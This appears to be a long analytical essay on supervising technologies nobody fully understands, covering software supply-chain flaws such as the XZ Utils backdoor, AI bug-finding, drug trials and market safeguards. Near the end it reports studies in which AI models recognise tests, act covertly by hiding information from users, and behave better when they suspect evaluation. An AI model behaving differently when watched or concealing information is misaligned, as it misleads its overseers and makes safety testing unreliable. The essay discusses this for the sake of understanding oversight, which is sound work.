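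More recent counts are also high. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten package collections. The Java projects named 5.4 packages on average and pulled in another 74.9, so the bakery's program is modest by comparison. The npm projects named 30.9 and pulled in another 52.8, while the Python projects named only 4.2 and pulled in another 6.1. A few huge projects raise the Java average, but 28% of the Java projects pulled in more than ten packages for each one they named. Comparing these figures with those from 2019 would not show how much npm has grown, because Arafat chose popular projects and included packages that only developers need.

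A patient programmer could explain almost any one of these packages. Explaining how they interact is harder, because 45 packages form 990 possible pairs, and a feature that is harmless in one package can be dangerous in combination with another. Programmers also have limited attention. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), developers complained that security tools produce so many warnings that the real threats are hard to pick out.

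### Three flaws and how people found them

In March 2012 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a package that encrypts web traffic, released a version with one missing check. An outsider could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw by reading the code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately while improving a testing tool, and named it Heartbleed. When it became public in April 2014, it affected roughly half a million websites. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and apparently few other people had looked closely.

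Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does. In September 2013 its developers added a feature that let it look up extra information while writing a record. An attacker who got a program to record specially written text could make Log4j fetch code from another computer and run it. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw in November 2021. The lookup feature worked as its developers intended, and so did the part of Java it relied on. Security researchers had described this kind of attack on Java at a conference in 2016, but Log4j stayed vulnerable for another five years.

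Programmers understood Log4Shell within days, but removing it has taken much longer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, written by a panel of US officials and industry experts, called it an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Thousands of other packages contained Log4j, and many companies could not quickly find where they used it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept a list of about 2,100 software vendors. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that about a third had fixed the flaw, while for more than half, nobody knew whether they were affected or had fixed it. However, Synack's *'Once-in-a-generation' Log4j vulnerability could linger for a decade* quotes the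 board's finding that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted.

The third flaw was deliberate. It was in XZ Utils, a file-compression package that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to the package for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many computers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning in late March, before the backdoor had spread beyond early and test versions of a few Linux systems.

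| Flaw | Released | Found or published | Detection lag | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | March 2012 | April 2014 | 2 years | Reading the code and, separately, a testing tool |
| Log4Shell | September 2013 | November 2021 | 8 years | A security engineer's report |
| XZ Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | 5 weeks | An odd half-second delay |

The last lag is short mainly because Freund was lucky and persistent, and the table leaves out any backdoors that nobody has noticed. XZ Utils weakens the claim that anyone can read open-source code. Jia Tan disguised the harmful part as compressed test data. He included a small piece needed to activate it only in the packaged release, so someone reading the public source would not have seen that piece.

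In all three cases, programmers explained how the flaw worked soon after someone found it, whereas railway engineers needed 28 years to get from a broken axle to usable rules about metal fatigue. With software, most of the delay comes before anyone notices the flaw and after it becomes widely known.

### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to shorten the second delay. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including their versions, makers and dependencies on one another. If the bakery had one, its developer could search it for Log4j in seconds. Without one, someone would have to examine every program the bakery runs, including those bought from companies that don't reveal their code.

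The current American guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partners in the United States and abroad. It calls for each list to include all transitive dependencies, however deep, and for a new list with each version of the software. The list's authors should also state which information they don't know and which they are withholding. The guidance raises the number of required pieces of information from seven to 17 but creates no legal duty to produce a list.

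US government agencies don't have to ask for one either. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew an earlier policy that required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices. Vought, who runs the White House budget office, called the policy's requirements "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may now choose to require SBOMs in their contracts, and they must still keep a complete inventory of their software. But that inventory might show that an agency runs a certain payroll program without showing that the program contains Log4j.

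The European Union is stricter. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of products with digital parts to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives December 2027 as the start date for the full product rules. But the SBOM need only cover the top level of dependencies, so a list of the bakery's five chosen packages could be enough, and makers need not publish it. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report any flaw that attackers are actively using. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix is available for a final report.

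SBOM uptake is hard to measure. In a 2021 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, 47% were producing or using SBOMs. CISA says use has grown since then but gives no figure. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a newer survey, by the Linux Foundation and an allied group, in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the European law. Greenbone sells security products, so it has reason to stress how unprepared companies are, but it did not run the survey.

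Buyers also cannot assume that a list is complete. TechInformed describes a 2023 study that ran six SBOM tools on 26 Java projects and found that the tools could list different dependencies for the same project. The new guidance sets no test for accuracy or completeness.

Even a perfect SBOM names components without explaining what they do. For the eight years that the Log4j flaw went unnoticed, it would have shown Log4j as an ordinary package. It would also have listed the dangerous version of XZ Utils under its correct name, and an authorised maintainer had made that release. Once a flaw is known, an SBOM shows which programs contain the faulty package, but not whether they ever use the faulty part. SBOMs can therefore help people respond to a known flaw, but do little to help them find one sooner.

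### Code that few people have read

AI coding tools are adding to what people have to review. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), by Abby Kearns, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security. Sixty per cent said AI tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, and 16% said the opposite. Teams reviewed transitive dependencies (the packages that their chosen packages rely on) only about half the time, and 58% said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could check it. These results are people's impressions, not counts of packages. Kearns runs ActiveState, which sponsored the survey and sells help with managing open-source packages.

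Before AI tools, somebody usually had to think through a piece of code to write it, although programmers have always pasted in some code they didn't follow. Now a person can submit a change that nobody has understood. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a package that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October, Stenberg (2026) wrote that some contributors send long AI-written explanations, and he suspects they do so because they don't understand their own changes. The project now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once.

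But AI has also brought curl more help. In *Daniel's week* of 5 December, Stenberg (2026) expected 2026 to be the project's best year for the number of people whose code it accepted. He thought AI had given many of the newcomers the help and confidence they needed. Curl's maintainers still check every contribution by hand, with AI reviewers as a second check, so somebody reads the new code, which a company can't be sure of if it releases code faster than its reviewers can read it.

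### More flaws found than fixed

AI tools also read code, and by 2026 they were finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. The reports that curl's maintainers received in 2025 included AI-written accounts of crashes that had never happened, in functions that did not exist, and in February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. From about March the reports became accurate and detailed, and there were far more of them. By May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), more than one was arriving each day, double the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024, and he was spending nearly all his days on them.

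In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle all but the most serious flaws in public so that more people could help. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to use the flaws. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern.

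Many of the new findings matter little. In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of supposed security flaws at once, after the project had joined its free scanning service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the fix suggested in the last report would have created the flaw it described. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Anthropic sent another 25 findings in early December, and the maintainers put them off until after their next release.

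Some of the findings are serious, however. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced an early release in October because of a high-severity flaw, the first in curl since 2023. *Daniel's week* of 14 November (Stenberg, 2026) credited Anthropic with finding it. The first scan of curl by Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had found only one minor problem. A nearly clean scan therefore doesn't show that code is nearly free of flaws, since a later search may find more.

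Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, carried the totals from May, so the two sets can be compared.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
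| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, while the number waiting for a patch roughly tripled. Some of the waiting flaws were reported recently, and maintainers need time to write fixes. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

By November the models had suggested 37,966 possible flaws, most of which are not in these totals. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 of those findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without an outside check. It says human review limits the pace.

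The firms' 94% confirmation rate is much higher than the 11% from curl's maintainers, but both could be accurate. The firms checked whether a flaw was real, so their count includes flaws that a maintainer may never fix. Curl's maintainers checked whether it could realistically harm users. Anthropic also prioritizes serious findings for outside review, but it had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity. Neither rate can safely be applied to the tens of thousands of findings that no outsider has checked.

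Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in the early figures suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic keeps a flaw secret for a time so that maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from checking its totals. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later confirm that it didn't alter the record. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the findings Anthropic had revealed and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people had presumably found the same flaws, and attackers can find them too.

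Checking the findings of an AI scan costs far more than running it. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before fixing anything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking before they contacted maintainers, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

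AI can also write fixes, with mixed results. Stenberg found that a few of Anthropic's suggested patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author of a study that found half of AI-written security patches don't work. Users can also be slow to install a fix that works. In the survey Kearns described, the most common reason for putting off a fix was fear of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%).

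All this searching will distort the record of detection lags. Suppose people find ten flaws this year, each a year old, and an AI tool finds ten more that are each 15 years old. The average detection lag rises from one year to eight, although the tool has made the software safer. Stenberg thinks the wave will probably slow eventually, and says new findings in curl tend to be less serious. That is encouraging, but curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and most packages have received far less attention.

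### Proving code correct

Formal verification can show that a program is free of some kinds of flaw, which finding flaws one at a time can never do. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, and then a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all inputs, while testers can try only some, as with the multiplication program that passed 120 tests.

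The specification has to be right, however. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input.

Until recently, proving that a program met its specification took too much work for most software. In 2009 Australian researchers did it for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a 200,000-line program would take about 460 person-years.

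AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects any wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or read its proofs. In 2024 Chenyuan Yang, Shan Lu and colleagues reported that their AI system, AutoVerus, had written correct proofs for more than 90% of 150 tasks in the Rust programming language. It finished more than half of the tasks in under 30 seconds or with no more than three calls to a language model. The tasks were short programs, and AI models have since become much better at writing proofs.

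People still have to decide what to prove. The top-level specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code, and someone had to check that it described what users wanted. A proof that the program never reads beyond the end of a message would have ruled out Heartbleed, and that requirement is simple to specify. Log4Shell is a harder case because the lookup feature did what its designers wanted, so a proof would have helped only if someone had thought to forbid running code from outside. A proof about the public source of XZ Utils would not have covered the altered files in the release that people installed.

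## When has supervision worked without explanation?

Few supervisors have had proof that a product will do what its makers specified, and many have had no explanation of how it works. American regulators let doctors use thalidomide again in 1998 without knowing how it harms embryos. Boiler codes drew little on thermodynamics, and circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall sharply, whatever the cause. If people can supervise a technology well without explaining it, a long delay in explaining it matters much less.

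### London's argument

In a 2019 essay on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London defended this way of working. Critics had argued that doctors shouldn't rely on a system that can't explain its diagnoses. London replied that medicine itself doesn't meet this standard, since doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked. Structural engineers can justify a bridge from theory because their theory is nearly complete, but medical theory has so many gaps that London thinks a well-tested result usually deserves more trust than the explanation offered for it.

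Doctors who trusted explanations too much have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, reasoning that this would leave less cancer to return. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many experts expected to protect them. They developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group.

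London proposes that regulators treat a medical AI system much as they treat a drug. They would approve it for a specific task, compare it with the best alternative on outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking it after approval. He thinks hospitals that choose a less accurate system because they can read its reasoning will miss diagnoses that a more accurate one would have caught.

One of London's examples partly counts against him. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, and found that having asthma seemed to lower the risk. The hospitals in the data had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home might have turned away people who badly needed treatment. London answers that the prediction was accurate for patients who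 get the usual care, so hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which someone has tested it. That advice is sound, but Caruana's team noticed the problem because they could read the rules of a simpler model trained on the same records. More accuracy tests on those records would not have revealed it, because the asthmatic patients in them really did die less often.

In a reply to this argument included in *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors are willing to use it and interpret its output well, and that both may be more likely if doctors can understand the system. The disagreement is narrower for systems that only advise. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, found the case against black boxes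 compelling for systems that act on their own, but not for all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### How a trial works without a mechanism

If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it to the sickest patients, who will then die more often even if the drug is harmless. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning patients at random to the drug or an identical-looking placebo. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If many more people then die in the group given the drug than luck can plausibly explain, researchers can conclude that the drug is probably the cause without knowing how it kills.

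Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that even randomised groups may differ by chance in a small trial, or become different later if more patients drop out of one than the other.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, damaged muscle often produces extra heartbeats. People who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, because the heart can slip into a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent these deaths. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s, although nobody had shown that patients who took them lived longer.

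The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing patients' extra heartbeats with drugs would benefit them. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how 27 medical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, the patients who in theory stood to benefit. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), counted these deaths over an average follow-up of ten months.

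| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate and killed roughly one in every 21 patients who took them. If they had made no difference, a split in deaths as uneven as 63 to 26 would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 trials. Individual doctors were unlikely to notice the harm. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and an extra death would not have seemed unusual among patients with damaged hearts.

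The investigators acted before they knew why the drugs were dangerous, and their 1991 report still described the mechanism as unknown. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, describe a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Where part of the muscle is short of blood, the signal can slow so unevenly that it circles back and starts the kind of rhythm the drug was supposed to prevent. Cardiologists were right that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they had missed a more important effect. The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, reports that they stopped that part early too, after excess deaths in patients' first two weeks on the drug.

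Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that doctors should trust trials over mechanisms when they understand the body poorly. Bennett Holman objects that specialists never agreed on the theory. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts Holman's version, in which Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats were linked to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. But the FDA and drug companies organised a conference on what evidence to require, led by a cardiologist with company support. The conference settled on a reduction in extra beats, and the companies then promoted the drugs heavily.

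Holman's history makes the theory seem less to blame, but it also weakens Howick's case for trials. Encainide and flecainide had already passed trials, but those trials counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. The theory made that substitute seem good enough. Even a reliable test can mislead supervisors if it measures a convenient substitute for the outcome they care about.

Even a trial that counts deaths cannot help supervisors who never see its results. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a similar drug, in which nine of 49 patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The investigators did not publish the results until 1993, when they acknowledged that earlier publication might have given a warning.

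CAST also left doctors unsure how widely its result applied. Most of its patients had recently had a heart attack, and many still had a poor blood supply to the heart. Yet doctors came to avoid flecainide in people with many other heart conditions, and Karakasis and colleagues think some of these patients could benefit from it. They cite a comparison of patients with stable coronary disease and an irregular pulse, in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of those on another class of drug. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but doctors had chosen the treatments, so the flecainide patients may have been healthier in ways the records didn't show. Doctors need some idea of why the drug killed people in CAST to judge which other patients the result applies to.

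### What trials miss

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. The drug may still cause it. If each person's chance of liver failure is p, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 could have liver failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no complications from their operations.

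Most new drugs reach the market after fewer than 3,000 people have tried them. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it. Applying the rule of three to their figures gives the limits below. Orphan medicines are those for rare diseases.

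| Group | People studied | Highest rate consistent with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| International minimum for one year's use | 100 | About 1 in 33 |
| Median orphan medicine | 333 | About 1 in 111 |
| Median of other medicines | 1,787 | About 1 in 600 |

The median for all new medicines fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, probably in part because companies now develop more drugs for small groups of patients. The rule also depends on doctors recognising a case when they see one. That is reasonable to expect with a rare kind of birth defect but not with a heart attack, which many patients would have had anyway.

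Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, and they often find safety problems. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports a study by Joseph Ross and colleagues of 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 32% of them had been the subject of a new safety warning or a withdrawal, and the first typically came about four years after approval. Only three were withdrawn. The FDA approves some cancer drugs early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs later needed a safety action, most often a new warning.

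Supervisors can be slow to act on what monitoring finds. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined medicines withdrawn in at least one country. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of harm and ten years to the first withdrawal. The delays were shorter for newer drugs, but recently launched drugs haven't been on the market long enough to show long delays.

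Monitoring after approval also lacks random assignment. Hammad and colleagues give the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers designed to spare the stomach. Doctors tend to prescribe them to patients who already have a high risk of stomach bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause the bleeding.

Combinations of drugs are even harder to test. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which n drugs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A patient who takes five drugs therefore has ten pairs that might interact, and one who takes ten has 45. *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* (Jimenez and Paccanaro, 2026) uses a database of 645 drugs, which make 207,690 pairs. To test every pair on 3,000 people, researchers would need more than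 600 million patients, and about 44 million combinations of three would remain untested.

Knowing even part of how a drug works is very useful for predicting its interactions with other drugs. Some drugs make the liver break down other substances faster. Doctors who know this can warn patients that such a drug will probably weaken certain hormonal contraceptives, without waiting for a trial of each combination.

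### When testing is enough

Behavioural testing has worked best for supervisors when the product stays the same after the test and people use it much as the testers did. Failures also need to be limited and easy to see, so that people can correct a mistake before it does too much damage. And the product must not behave differently because someone is testing it. None of the technologies discussed so far meets all of these conditions.

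| | Stays the same? | Used as tested? | Failures visible and limited? | Unaffected by testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Partly: trials leave out many patients and most combinations | Partly: common illnesses can hide the harm | Yes |
| Boilers | No: they corrode and wear | Mostly: inspectors test above working pressure | Yes: explosions are obvious and local | Yes |
| Markets | No: firms keep changing their programs | No: nobody can rehearse a crash | Visible, but they spread within minutes | No: traders adapt to the rules |
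| Software | Only until the next update | Partly: attackers look for untested inputs | Often neither | Usually, unless someone has hidden harmful code |

Supervisors have sometimes made up for a missing condition. Boilers wear out, so steamboat inspectors retested them every year. Nobody can test a market in advance, so exchanges rely on circuit breakers to halt trading. Software is the least reassuring of the four, because a flaw can go unseen for years in thousands of products, as the Log4j flaw did.

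The people responsible for a tablet or a boiler can know when it is being tested, even though the object itself can't. Boiler operators could interfere with a safety valve once the inspector had gone, so the 1852 steamboat law required a locked one. Volkswagen built the deception into its diesel cars, using software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

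### AI models that recognise tests

AI models meet these conditions less well than medicines do. Developers replace them often. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and its successor that May. Some drugs in Ross's study ran into problems, typically after about four years, and few AI models stay in use that long. But AI developers can discover a rare failure much sooner than drug companies can, because millions of people may use a new model within days and its developer can record what it does. The developer can also withdraw the model within hours.

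People also use AI models in far more ways than anyone can test, and some users work hard to get round the safeguards. By the rule of three, a model that passes three million tests without a dangerous failure could still have a true failure rate of one in a million. At a billion requests a day, that would be 1,000 dangerous failures a day. This calculation is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of real requests.

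Some failures are easy to see, such as code that crashes, but it is harder to spot a subtle security flaw in code that runs well or medical advice that is plausible but wrong. Because everyone uses copies of the same model, the same mistake can also happen in many places at once.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given a random test and a random real conversation, it would pick out the test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92.

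This ability matters because some models behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described a training method to stop models acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users. It cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model suspecting a test, in which case it would not carry over fully to real use.

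Anthropic reported a similar problem the same month. In about one in eight conversations with an automated auditor, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

These experiments used artificial situations, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. But more capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, and a model could recognise one without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, even millions of clean results would be weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

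Like the West Virginia researchers, testers can measure real use. A developer can monitor a deployed model, or have a new model answer real past requests, which contain fewer clues that it is being tested. Both methods help less with rare and dangerous situations, such as a chance to disable a monitoring system, because testers usually have to invent them.

### Safeguards outside the model

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He said many of the most effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers before users see them, don't require anyone to look inside the model. He warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability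 from its power, which depends on what people connect the model to. For example, a model that can draft payments but needs a person to send them can't empty an account by itself.

Kapoor is right that these safeguards avoid some of the trouble with tests. A filter checks the answer a real user is about to get, so it can catch bad answers from a model that behaves well only in tests. Limits on what a model can do, much like circuit breakers, reduce the damage from failures nobody predicted.

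But a filter has to recognise a bad answer. It can do this fairly well for instructions for making a known poison, but much less well for a flawed argument or a security hole that its builders would have missed. As models improve, companies also give up more by limiting a model's power, because they pay for AI agents partly so that people don't have to approve every step. A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers overnight can set a maximum payment, but it can't also have someone check each invoice.

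## Why has understanding caught up in some cases and not in others?

Programmers explained the Log4j flaw within days, while pharmacologists still disagree about how lithium works after 77 years. The table compares the four fields on six conditions that might explain such differences.

| | Engines and structures | Medicines | Markets | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object stay fixed? | Mostly: a design can stay in use for decades | Yes | No: firms keep rewriting their programs | Each version does, but new versions come constantly |
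| Can people take it apart? | Yes | The drug, yes; the patient, only in part | No: nobody can rerun a crash | Yes, if they have the code |
| What instruments exist? | Test rigs, wind tunnels, microscopes | Crystallography, gene editing, animal tests | Order records, with imperfect clocks | Testing tools, scanners, AI models |
| Who may see the data? | Makers and official inquiries | Makers and regulators; others see what is published | Regulators and exchanges; few outsiders | Anyone for open source, otherwise the owner |
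| Who pays for explanation? | Owners, insurers, governments | Governments and drug companies | Regulators, and firms for their own use | Some companies; often unpaid volunteers |
| Does anyone profit from concealment? | Sometimes, as with Volkswagen | Sometimes, if a trial goes badly | Yes: strategies are trade secrets | Yes: attackers, and some sellers |

### Which conditions separate the cases

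Medicines are the most stable of the four but have the longest explanation lags, so stability evidently does not make something quick to explain. It does keep old explanations useful, so explanations of medicines accumulate. Vane's 1971 account of aspirin applies to every tablet on sale today. Some explanations of markets, by contrast, go out of date. A perfect account of the trading programs of May 2010 would mostly describe programs that firms have since replaced.

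How quickly people can explain something seems to depend more on whether they can take it apart and run it again. Spescha argues that sciences progress fastest when their tests are quick, cheap and easy to run side by side, which favours small physical objects over large systems such as economies. This fits the reconstruction lags fairly well. A programmer can rerun faulty code in seconds, and investigators could test a Comet in a water tank, but nobody can replay the flash crash with one trader removed. Drugs fall in between, because researchers can run many tests on cells and mice but have to guess how well the results apply to people.

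The same argument does not explain why problems can take so long to detect. Software is the easiest of the four to take apart, yet the Log4j flaw went unnoticed for eight years because nobody had tried an input that would expose it.

Understanding depended on new instruments in some cases but not in others. Biochemists needed X-ray crystallography to see where aspirin sits in its enzyme, but Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines by reasoning.

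Access to data matters most in markets. For *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews across an industry they call notoriously secretive. One London firm, Tyler Capital, gave them access they describe as rare, letting them watch its staff at work and read its incident reports. Regulators have much better access than academics, but their records are split between an audit trail and an older request system. They still need the older system for customers' names, but according to the SEC it covers only completed trades. An investigator who suspects spoofing must therefore look for the cancelled orders in the audit trail and the customer in the older system.

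Funding does not explain the difference well. Governments and companies spend heavily on research into how drugs work and still can't explain some of the oldest ones, while programmers quickly explained Heartbleed, a flaw in a software package with one full-time developer. Concealment doesn't explain the difference either, because it occurs in all four fields. But it can delay the discovery of a particular problem, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

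These comparisons can suggest causes but can't show how large their effects are. With only four fields and six conditions, many combinations of causes would fit equally well, and most of the cases were chosen because they are famous.

### Understanding more while falling behind

Suppose a system has 100 parts and engineers can explain 50 of them. The number of parts grows by 20% a year and the number of explained parts by 10%. After t years,

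coverage = 50% × (1.10/1.20)ᵗ.

| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 100 | 249 | 619 |
| Explained | 50 | 81 | 130 |
| Unexplained | 50 | 168 | 489 |
| Coverage | 50% | 32% | 21% |

By year 10 in the table, the explained stock has grown about 2.6 times and the unexplained stock almost tenfold. An engineer could truthfully say that people understand more about the system than ever, and a critic could reply that they are falling behind, without the two disagreeing on any of the numbers. Predicting whether the trend will reverse would require knowing how the two growth rates are changing.

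The model counts all parts equally, although some matter far more than others. Explaining 21% of the parts may be enough if those 130 perform nearly all the functions that could hurt somebody. But if they are the easy ones to explain and the dangerous parts are among the other 489, that figure overstates how much of the danger we understand.

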